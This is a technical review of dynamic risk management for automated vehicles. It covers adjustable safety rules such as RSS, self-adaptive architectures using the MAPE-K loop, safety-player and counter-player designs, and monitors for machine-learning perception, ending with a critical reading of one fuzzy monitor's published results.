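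How much a car gains from adjusting its safety requirements depends on how well it can estimate its own uncertainty. Schleiß, Zafar and colleagues (2024), in *Taxonomy of Safe Uncertainty Handling in the Context of Dynamic Risk Management*, sorted methods for handling uncertainty by how useful they make the system and how well engineers can assure them. They identified precise and trustworthy uncertainty estimates as a major factor in making the system more useful. A car that overestimates its uncertainty drives almost as cautiously as one designed for the worst case.

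### The dispute over fixed rules

The distance formula for the two trucks comes from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules for automated driving that Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua published in 2017. A monitor based on RSS uses measured speeds and fixed assumptions about reaction times and braking to calculate the distance a car needs, and it intervenes when the car gets too close.

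People often call RSS "dynamic" safety assurance because the distance it requires changes with speed. Trapp disagrees and compares it to the light barriers that stop a machine when someone reaches into it. Apart from speed, the values in the formula stay the same even when road conditions change. At 50 km/h, a car that brakes at 8 m/s² on a dry road needs 12 metres to stop, but on snow it may brake at only 2 m/s² and need 48 metres. Engineers therefore have to choose between a snow value that makes the car keep far too much distance in summer and a dry-road value that is unsafe in winter.

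Schneider and colleagues add that human drivers break the RSS rules quite often in ordinary traffic. A car that always obeys them may therefore drive too cautiously, which does not necessarily make it safer and may even make it less safe. They propose keeping RSS but adjusting its parameters to the current risk and the system's current capabilities. Others have already proposed risk-aware versions of RSS, but Trapp objects that many of these mix the monitor with the logic that adapts it, which makes the adaptation harder to control.

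The main argument for fixed rules is that they are easier to verify. Engineers can thoroughly check a short formula with a few inputs, and Schneider and colleagues themselves describe simple, conventional safety channels as easy to assure. A monitor that adapts to the weather must also detect snow reliably. If detection fails, the formula gives the wrong distance, even if engineers have checked it carefully. *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems* (Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues, 2024) reports similar conclusions from a seminar that Trapp co-organised. Participants thought that formal methods, which prove properties mathematically, would work well for monitors and other protective layers but were unlikely to become feasible for neural networks.

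Schneider and colleagues suggest combining the two. More intelligent outer layers, possibly using AI, would steer the car away from trouble, and a simple innermost layer would be responsible for safety. Ideally, the inner layer would rarely have to act. However, this arrangement limits the possible gain, because if the innermost rule always requires the following distance for a snowy road, no outer layer can let the car follow other cars more closely in summer. Engineers can relax that rule only if they trust the information about the road as much as the rule itself.

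### How deep the adaptation goes

Trapp sorts these approaches with an "iceberg" model. The visible tip is the change in the system's architecture, such as a switch to another sensor or algorithm. The safety requirements that justify the change are below the surface, and the risk from which engineers derived those requirements is at the bottom. A system whose own analysis reaches deeper is more flexible, but it takes over more responsibility from engineers and is harder to assure.

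At the architecture level, engineers do the risk analysis and write the safety concept in advance, and the system chooses among configurations they approved. Trapp's example is a car that drives into a cold, foggy valley. The drop in temperature disrupts the sensor that measures how fast the car is turning, so the car uses an estimate until it has recalibrated the sensor. The estimate is less accurate, so the components that depend on it also have to change their settings. The contracts behind ConSerts belong to this level. So does a monitor that switches between approved braking values for dry and wet roads, provided the engineers have shown which value is safe in which conditions.

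To illustrate the requirements level, Trapp imagines a people mover, a small driverless shuttle, in a crowded area. Above 5 km/h, it follows safety concept A and stops as soon as a pedestrian gets too close. Under this concept it could never set off again in a crowd, so from a standstill it follows concept B. It monitors whether people are paying attention, moves slowly into gaps and checks that they make way, much as a human driver would. The two concepts need different components and settings, so the shuttle first selects the requirements and then finds the configuration that best meets them. Because these steps are separate, engineers can add a new sensor without rewriting the requirements.

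Concept B relies on judging whether people have noticed the shuttle, which is a difficult perception task. The low speed makes errors less serious. At 5 km/h, even gentle braking at 4 m/s² stops the shuttle within about 25 centimetres, plus the distance it covers while reacting. Researchers in Kaiserslautern are working on a similar problem. RRLab's *Dynamic Risk Managment for Autonomous Vehicles in Pedestrian Zones* argues that worst-case assumptions about pedestrians leave such vehicles standing still too often. It describes a project that aims to integrate models that predict behaviour and risk into automated driving functions, drawing on work at IESE and the university, and then to carry out an evaluation.

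### Who decides which risk is acceptable

Trapp maintains that none of these systems decides for itself what risk is acceptable. A car may calculate a risk by multiplying the probability of a collision by its likely severity, but engineers decided beforehand that a car following this calculation would be safe enough. As he puts it, "The system does not reason about risk, we reason about risk". He says the same of his own method, which uses exposure, controllability and severity only to adapt requirements by fixed rules. He wants the judgement about acceptable risk to stay with people.

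His description of what machines can do, written in January 2023, is out of date because a language model can now draft a plausible hazard analysis. His recommendation still holds because it concerns who should be responsible for the decision.

On this reading, "dynamic risk management" means measuring known risk factors during operation and responding within limits that people have set. Schneider and colleagues, who prefer the term, describe something similar, with an added layer that adjusts parameters engineers would otherwise fix during development. The disagreement is therefore mostly about the name. Whether the system stays within limits set by people is less clear when a network like SINADRA's learns from data how likely a pedestrian is to step out. Engineers still set the threshold, but the learned probabilities determine how often the car crosses it, and an error in them changes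 the real risk without anyone deciding to accept more.

Someone also has to set the threshold. Salem, Kirschbaum and colleagues (2023), in *Risk Management Core*, note that EU Regulation 2022/1426 requires the manufacturer of an automated driving system to define the criteria for acceptable risk. ISO 26262 is little help with this because it prescribes measures for each ASIL without stating what remaining risk is acceptable or how much each measure reduces the risk. This worked for driver assistance because a person could overrule the system, so human driving served as the yardstick. From Level 3 upwards, where the driver no longer has to watch the road, there is no agreed yardstick. Salem and colleagues leave the choice of criteria out of their framework because it requires negotiation within society.

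In a talk for SafeTRANS's *Assuring safety of autonomous systems* (2020), Adler discussed ways to show that a system understands its situation well enough. In another talk for SafeTRANS, he called dynamic risk management a kind of "artificial morality" that must agree with the values of individuals and society. The comparison fits because a rule that lets a car save time by passing closer to a pedestrian accepts more risk to that person. Participants in Troubitsyna's seminar also saw a need for a common understanding of which risks are acceptable when a vehicle leaves its operational design domain.

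### What the standards allow

ISO 26262 is based on the assumption that engineers can produce all the safety evidence at design time, as Reich and colleagues point out. Warg, Skoglund and colleagues, who include engineers from Zenuity and Volvo, argue that the hazard analysis in the 2018 edition does not directly suit automated driving systems, because the number of relevant situations may be vast and an automated car can itself make decisions that reduce the risk. According to Salem and colleagues, ISO 21448, the companion standard for hazards that arise without a fault, mostly refers back to ISO 26262 for evaluating risk.

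Trapp's restriction makes his approach easier to reconcile with these standards. If engineers rate every situation in advance, write the rules for switching between variants and verify each variant, the car only carries out a safety function that depends on the situation, rather than performing a new hazard analysis. The engineers can present the evidence for that function before the car goes on sale. They would still have to show that the car identifies the situation reliably, and the number of variants could become very large. A car that added hazards to the list or changed their ratings on its own would not fit the procedure.

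Adler said in 2020 that two newer documents, the American standard UL 4600 for autonomous products and the German application rule VDE-AR-E 2842-61, treated dynamic risk management as a core concept, but that it was still unclear how to certify that a system will always understand its situation well enough. In 2024, Schneider and colleagues still considered it an open research question whether AI-based risk models can ever have safety measures as effective as those for conventional software. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*, found that the car industry's AI safety standards lagged behind general AI standards on how a system's behaviour depends on data and how to assure the system throughout its life.

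The institute is now working on part of this problem in a project with 24 partners from the road and rail industries and research. Fraunhofer IKS's *CONTROL* describes a common framework for safety arguments about vehicles that continuously assess whether they can operate safely. The institute is contributing a tool that analyses the remaining risk when cameras, radar and laser scanners give conflicting readings, for instance in dense fog. The project has a budget of 29 million euros and runs from October 2025 to September 2028.

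## Building and monitoring a system that adapts itself

A car that relaxes a safety limit on the highway needs software that detects the change of road, selects a new configuration and switches to it. To build such software, Trapp draws on research into self-adaptive systems, a field about twenty years old when he described it in Fraunhofer IKS's *Understanding Self-Adaptive Systems* (2022). The field's main design rule is to split the software into a managed system and a managing system. The managed system does the actual work, such as detecting objects, planning a path and steering. The managing system observes the managed system and its surroundings, and switches it to another configuration when that would work better.

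### Predefined modes instead of scattered rules

In products that already adapt without this split, the software sets a flag when a sensor fails or it starts to rain, and if-then-else statements throughout the code react to the flag. Trapp argues that such rules are too rigid for an uncertain environment and that their combinations soon become too numerous to test. He says a system can end up with more configurations than there are atoms in the universe. Just 266 independent yes-or-no settings allow about 10⁸⁰ combinations, a common estimate for the number of atoms. Many of these combinations can never occur, but engineers would have to reverse-engineer the code to find out which.

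He recommends mode management instead. Each component has a few predefined modes with adjustable parameters. A path planner, for instance, might offer several algorithms, each with a maximum speed and a minimum distance. Engineers specify the conditions under which each mode is allowed and how it affects the rest of the system, but they don't specify when to use it. The managing system searches the allowed combinations for the configuration c that maximizes the utility U(c, x) in the current context x, subject to R(c, x) ≤ R_max, where R is the remaining risk and R_max is the limit that people have set.

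Because the engineers define all the modes explicitly, they can check in advance that no allowed combination is inconsistent or leaves components waiting for each other forever. But the number of combinations grows quickly, and ten components with four modes each give about a million. Trapp therefore advises keeping only the modes that make a large difference to utility.

He expects the objection that this is just if-then-else programming, and replies that the system searches for the best combination instead of following a fixed rule. That is true of the search, but people still write the rules that define when a mode is safe, and a missing rule is as dangerous as a missing branch in the code. The practical advantage is that reviewers find all these rules in one place. Wörter, Kreutz and colleagues at IKS built a version of this with service contracts, which either trigger a degraded mode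 or find the best configuration at runtime, and evaluated it in an intersection scenario.

### How the system carries out a change

The managing system runs a loop called MAPE-K, which Jeffrey Kephart and David Chess described in 2003. The name stands for monitor, analyse, plan and execute, plus the knowledge that all four steps use. The car whose turning-rate (yaw-rate) sensor loses its calibration in a cold valley shows how the loop works.

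Suppose, with invented numbers, that the sensor is accurate to 0.1 degrees per second and the estimator that can replace it is accurate to 1 degree per second. The lane-keeping function has a precise mode, which needs an accuracy of 0.2 degrees per second and allows 130 km/h, and a tolerant mode, which needs only 1.5 and allows 80 km/h. In the monitoring step, the managing system detects that the sensor has failed its self-check. The analysis step shows that the precise mode is no longer allowed but the estimator can be used with the tolerant mode. The planning step sets the order of the changes, and the last step carries them out. Once the sensor has recalibrated, the loop reverses the changes, but it must bring the sensor back into use before lane keeping returns to the precise mode.

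Switching between modes can itself be dangerous. A car that brakes gently at 2 m/s² needs about seven seconds to slow from 130 to 80 km/h, and during that time it is driving faster than the tolerant mode allows. Engineers therefore have to show that both the modes and the transitions between them are safe.

They also have to state what each mode assumes about the surroundings. Fraunhofer IKS suggests a contract for every configuration, which can include conditions such as a dry road. For example, a car can estimate its turning rate by dividing the speed difference between its left and right wheels by the distance between them, but this fails when a wheel slips. If the cold that disabled the sensor has also made the road icy, the car can't rely on this estimate either and needs a third option, such as slowing down and stopping.

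The knowledge in the loop consists of models at runtime. These are machine-readable descriptions of the system's requirements, architecture and context, linked to the running system so that they reflect its current state. Safety models at runtime do the same for safety cases, safety concepts and safety analyses. Trapp prefers them because they are deterministic and traceable, and use the same concepts as safety engineers. An engineer can reconstruct afterwards why the car switched to a configuration, which would be much harder with a trained neural network. Trapp recommends separating adaptive safety control from the part of the managing system that optimizes utility, but does not always consider this necessary.

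### Learning from failures and collecting evidence

No set of modes covers every situation, so Trapp adds a slower outer loop that includes people. When the managing system finds no good configuration, it reports the situation and the reason to the engineers, who then revise the adaptation goals or the managing system. Trapp argues that this report helps them more than raw video from the camera that failed. However, the report can describe the failure only in terms the models already contain, so the engineers will still need the video if the cause is something nobody modelled, such as an unusual reflection on the road.

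AutoDevSafeOps, a German research project on car software, turned this into a development process. SafeTRANS lists its seven phases as plan, create, verify, package, configure, release and monitor, with safety work and certification evidence built into the cycle. According to Fraunhofer IKS's *AutoDevSafeOps*, the institute developed concepts for runtime monitoring and integrated an assistant for driving through construction zones. It validated the assistant with synthetic field data, so this part of the work did not show how well the cycle learns from real traffic.

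Cars already on the road can also collect evidence for unreleased software. In shadow mode, a new component processes live sensor data but does not affect the car. In Trapp's version, which he calls "predictive assurance", engineers identify what evidence is missing from the safety argument for a future release, and the current release collects it.

In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) developed a way to evaluate such evidence separately for each situation, such as fog at dawn. They tested it with a neural network that detects people and vehicles, using images from BDD100K, a large collection of labelled images from American roads. For r detections and s misses, the estimated detection rate is (r + 1)/(r + s + 2), and the uncertainty is 2/(r + s + 2).

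| Situation | People detected | People missed | Estimated detection rate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65% | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58% | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25% | 0.083 |

The detector does worse in fog at dawn or dusk than the overall figure of 65 per cent suggests. That group contains only 22 people, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 to 44 per cent. Engineers could collect more data or keep the car off the road in those conditions. When the car's situation is uncertain, the method divides each observation among the possible situations. If the estimated probability of rain is 80 per cent, for example, a miss counts as 0.8 of a miss in rain and 0.2 of a miss in dry weather.

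The amount of evidence needed is a serious obstacle. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a component fails less than once in 10,000 cases, engineers need about 30,000 failure-free cases for every situation. Five conditions with four values each produce 1,024 situations. Herd and colleagues acknowledge this growth. They also acknowledge that their method assumes a constant failure rate within each situation, counts a missed distant pedestrian the same as a near one, and does not cover situations nobody listed. Their images had labels showing where the people are. A car in shadow mode has no such labels, so it would need another way to detect what it missed, such as a second sensor or a later, closer view.

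### The safety-player and the counter-player

*Safety-Counter-Player* (Trapp, Herd and Frank, 2025) proposes a different way to divide the work, between a safety-player and a counter-player. The safety-player is the last line of defence. It considers only safety and intervenes only when absolutely necessary. The counter-player optimizes how well the system does its job. It may use AI, cloud data and radio messages from other vehicles because it is outside the safety-critical path. If it makes a mistake, the safety-player should still prevent an accident.

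The counter-player is meant to make the car useful while keeping an intervention unlikely. It predicts what people nearby intend to do and prepares alternatives in case the prediction is wrong. If a pedestrian seems to be waiting at the kerb, the car can continue smoothly instead of slowing to a worst-case speed, provided it can still stop if the pedestrian steps out.

This resembles the established Simplex architecture, in which a safety monitor switches from a learned controller to a simpler, safer one. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes tests of such a design on an inverted pendulum and a small rover, where it effectively handled unsafe behaviour by the AI components. Trapp's safety-player adds an alertness value between 0 and 1, which gives the counter-player time to change its plan before intervention becomes necessary. For example, the value could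 rise from 0 when a pedestrian is 24.1 metres ahead to 1 at 9.6 metres.

Those are Trapp's braking distances for comfortable and for the hardest possible braking. His talk gives no speed or deceleration. The values of 50 km/h, 4 m/s² and 10 m/s² are inferred from the distances, which would also fit a car at about 45 km/h braking at 3.2 and 8 m/s². Neither distance includes reaction time, and half a second at 50 km/h would add almost seven metres to each.

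Separating comfort from safety lets Trapp leave comfortable braking to the counter-player and base the safety-player's limit on the hardest possible braking. This gives the counter-player another 14.5 metres in which to act, but it removes the margin that assuming comfortable braking would provide. As with RSS, the limit is safe only if the assumption about the road holds. If a wet road allows only 6 m/s², a car at 50 km/h needs 16 metres to stop. If the safety-player waited until the car was 9.6 metres from a pedestrian, the car would still be travelling at about 32 km/h when it reached them.

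Trapp wants the counter-player to be highly reliable and to follow basic safety principles, partly because every unnecessary emergency stop creates a risk for the traffic behind. He does not ask for the full rigour that safety-critical software requires. The safety-player can stop for a pedestrian only if it detects one, and in many cars that detection depends on machine learning.

### Monitoring perception

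Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, explain why machine learning perception is hard to monitor. A conventional safety monitor should be simple, so that engineers can rely on it. On an industrial robot, for example, it can compare the braking distance with the laser-measured distance to the nearest obstacle. But such a monitor depends on its measurements being correct. If a neural network processing camera images misses a pedestrian, checking the braking distance won't reveal the error. The network's confidence score isn't a safe guide either, because networks can be wrong with high confidence.

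One solution is to look for the same object in a second way. Trapp's talk includes a design that pairs a person detector with separate detectors for body parts. Another component checks and combines their results. If the body-part detectors find a head and legs where the person detector finds nobody, the system has reason to be cautious.

Another approach is to learn the conditions in which perception fails and adapt to them. Salvi, Weiss and Trapp (2023), in *Adaptively Managing Reliability of Machine Learning Perception under Changing Operating Conditions*, learned how operating conditions affect perception and used this to reconfigure it, which they found improved perception in a case study on automated driving. Fraunhofer IKS's *New approach to mitigate the unknown environmental impact on perception* (2023) puts the gain in reliability at "ten-fold" for a perception pipeline that combines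 several sensors in conditions such as rain, snow and fog. This does not mean that a car becomes ten times safer. The institute does not say how it measured reliability or what it compared the pipeline with. A drop in errors from 50 to 5 per cent and one from 0.1 to 0.01 per cent would both be ten-fold, but only the second would come close to what a safety case needs.

### The 2025 fuzzy monitor

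In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025) describe a monitor that learns when an object detector is likely to miss something and expresses this in rules people can read. They tested it with YOLOv5x6, a publicly available detector, on BDD100K images. After removing images with incomplete labels, they used 6,127 for training and 2,626 for validation.

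They described each image by eight properties, including weather, type of road, time of day, brightness and contrast, and recorded whether the detector had missed an object. The learning method groups similar conditions around a typical example, or prototype. An image belongs to a group to a degree

μ(o) = 1 / (1 + ‖o − p‖²/σ²)

where o stands for the image's properties, p for the prototype and σ² for the spread of the group. The value is 1 at the prototype and falls with distance. Each group has a rule that predicts whether the detector will be reliable. The method takes in one image at a time, first predicting the result and then learning from it, so engineers can continue the training when new data arrive.

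The training produced ten groups. The rules predicted unreliable detection in two of them, one containing certain dark images of city streets on clear nights and the other certain images of city streets on overcast days. Salvi and colleagues excluded both groups from the detector's operational design domain and specified the domain in the ISO 34503 standard format. About 87 per cent of the validation images fell within it. Engineers can read and question this specification, which is the method's clearest advantage over a neural network that only outputs a warning.

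They then used the remaining eight groups in a safety argument about a stopped car ahead. The miss rate over these groups was 0.23 per frame, including an allowance for sampling error. At 40 km/h and ten frames per second, the car travels 1.11 metres per frame. With one stopped car every 500 metres, and each encounter counted as a single frame, a stopped car appears in one frame out of 450, a rate of 2.2×10⁻³. Multiplying the two rates gives

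0.23 × 2.2×10⁻³ ≈ 5.1×10⁻⁴ per frame

The calculation deliberately treats every miss as a crash, which would mean a collision about every three minutes. In the same scenario, the tracking software keeps tracking a detected car until the detector has missed it nine times in a row, and it takes another five misses to cause a crash. If misses were independent, the probability of fourteen in a row would be about one in a billion (0.23¹⁴). The actual probability is much higher, because whatever hides a car in one frame usually hides it in the next. The real risk depends on how strongly consecutive misses are linked, which the study did not measure.

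In a second experiment, Salvi and colleagues compared their monitor with three other learned monitors and one that raised alarms at random. They counted a miss as hazardous if it would lead to a collision with a stopped car, and they measured three shares of all frames. Safety gain is the share with a hazardous miss that the monitor flagged, residual hazard is the share with a hazardous miss that it did not flag, and availability cost is the share it flagged without good reason. The last column of the table follows from the first two.

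| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Hazardous misses caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random alarms | 0.0015 | 0.0023 | 0.43 | 40% |
| Naive Bayes | 0.0022 | 0.0035 | 0.39 | 38% |
| Decision tree | 0.0011 | 0.0038 | 0.40 | 23% |
| Neural network | 0.0048 | 0.0009 | 0.77 | 85% |
| Fuzzy monitor | 0.0 | 0.0050 | 0.03 | 0% |

The fuzzy monitor caught none of the hazardous misses and left the highest residual hazard of the five monitors. It rarely interrupted the system unnecessarily, but a monitor that never raised an alarm would have had the same safety gain and residual hazard without reducing availability.

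Salvi and colleagues nevertheless claim in the abstract a greater increase in safety than existing monitors achieved, while maintaining availability. They attribute the low safety gain to the restricted domain, which already excludes conditions where the detector is unreliable and so leaves little to improve. Hazardous misses were rare, at about half a per cent of frames. But this explanation does not support the claim, because the other monitors caught some hazardous misses in the same restricted domain.

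The results don't show that the other monitors were good either. Hazardous misses occurred in only about a dozen validation images, or half a per cent, so a single image changes the last column by about eight percentage points. The neural network caught 85 per cent of the hazardous misses, but it also raised an alarm in most harmless frames, and random alarms at the same rate would have caught about 77 per cent. Safety gain and residual hazard together cover all hazardous misses, so they should add up to the same total for every monitor. The totals range from 0.38 to 0.57 per cent, so the five monitors were apparently not scored on exactly the same data.

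The fuzzy monitor did somewhat better when all misses were counted, hazardous or not. Misses occurred in about 41 per cent of frames, and 55 per cent of the monitor's alarms were correct, so an alarm was some evidence of a miss. But the monitor raised so few alarms that it caught only about 4 per cent of all misses.
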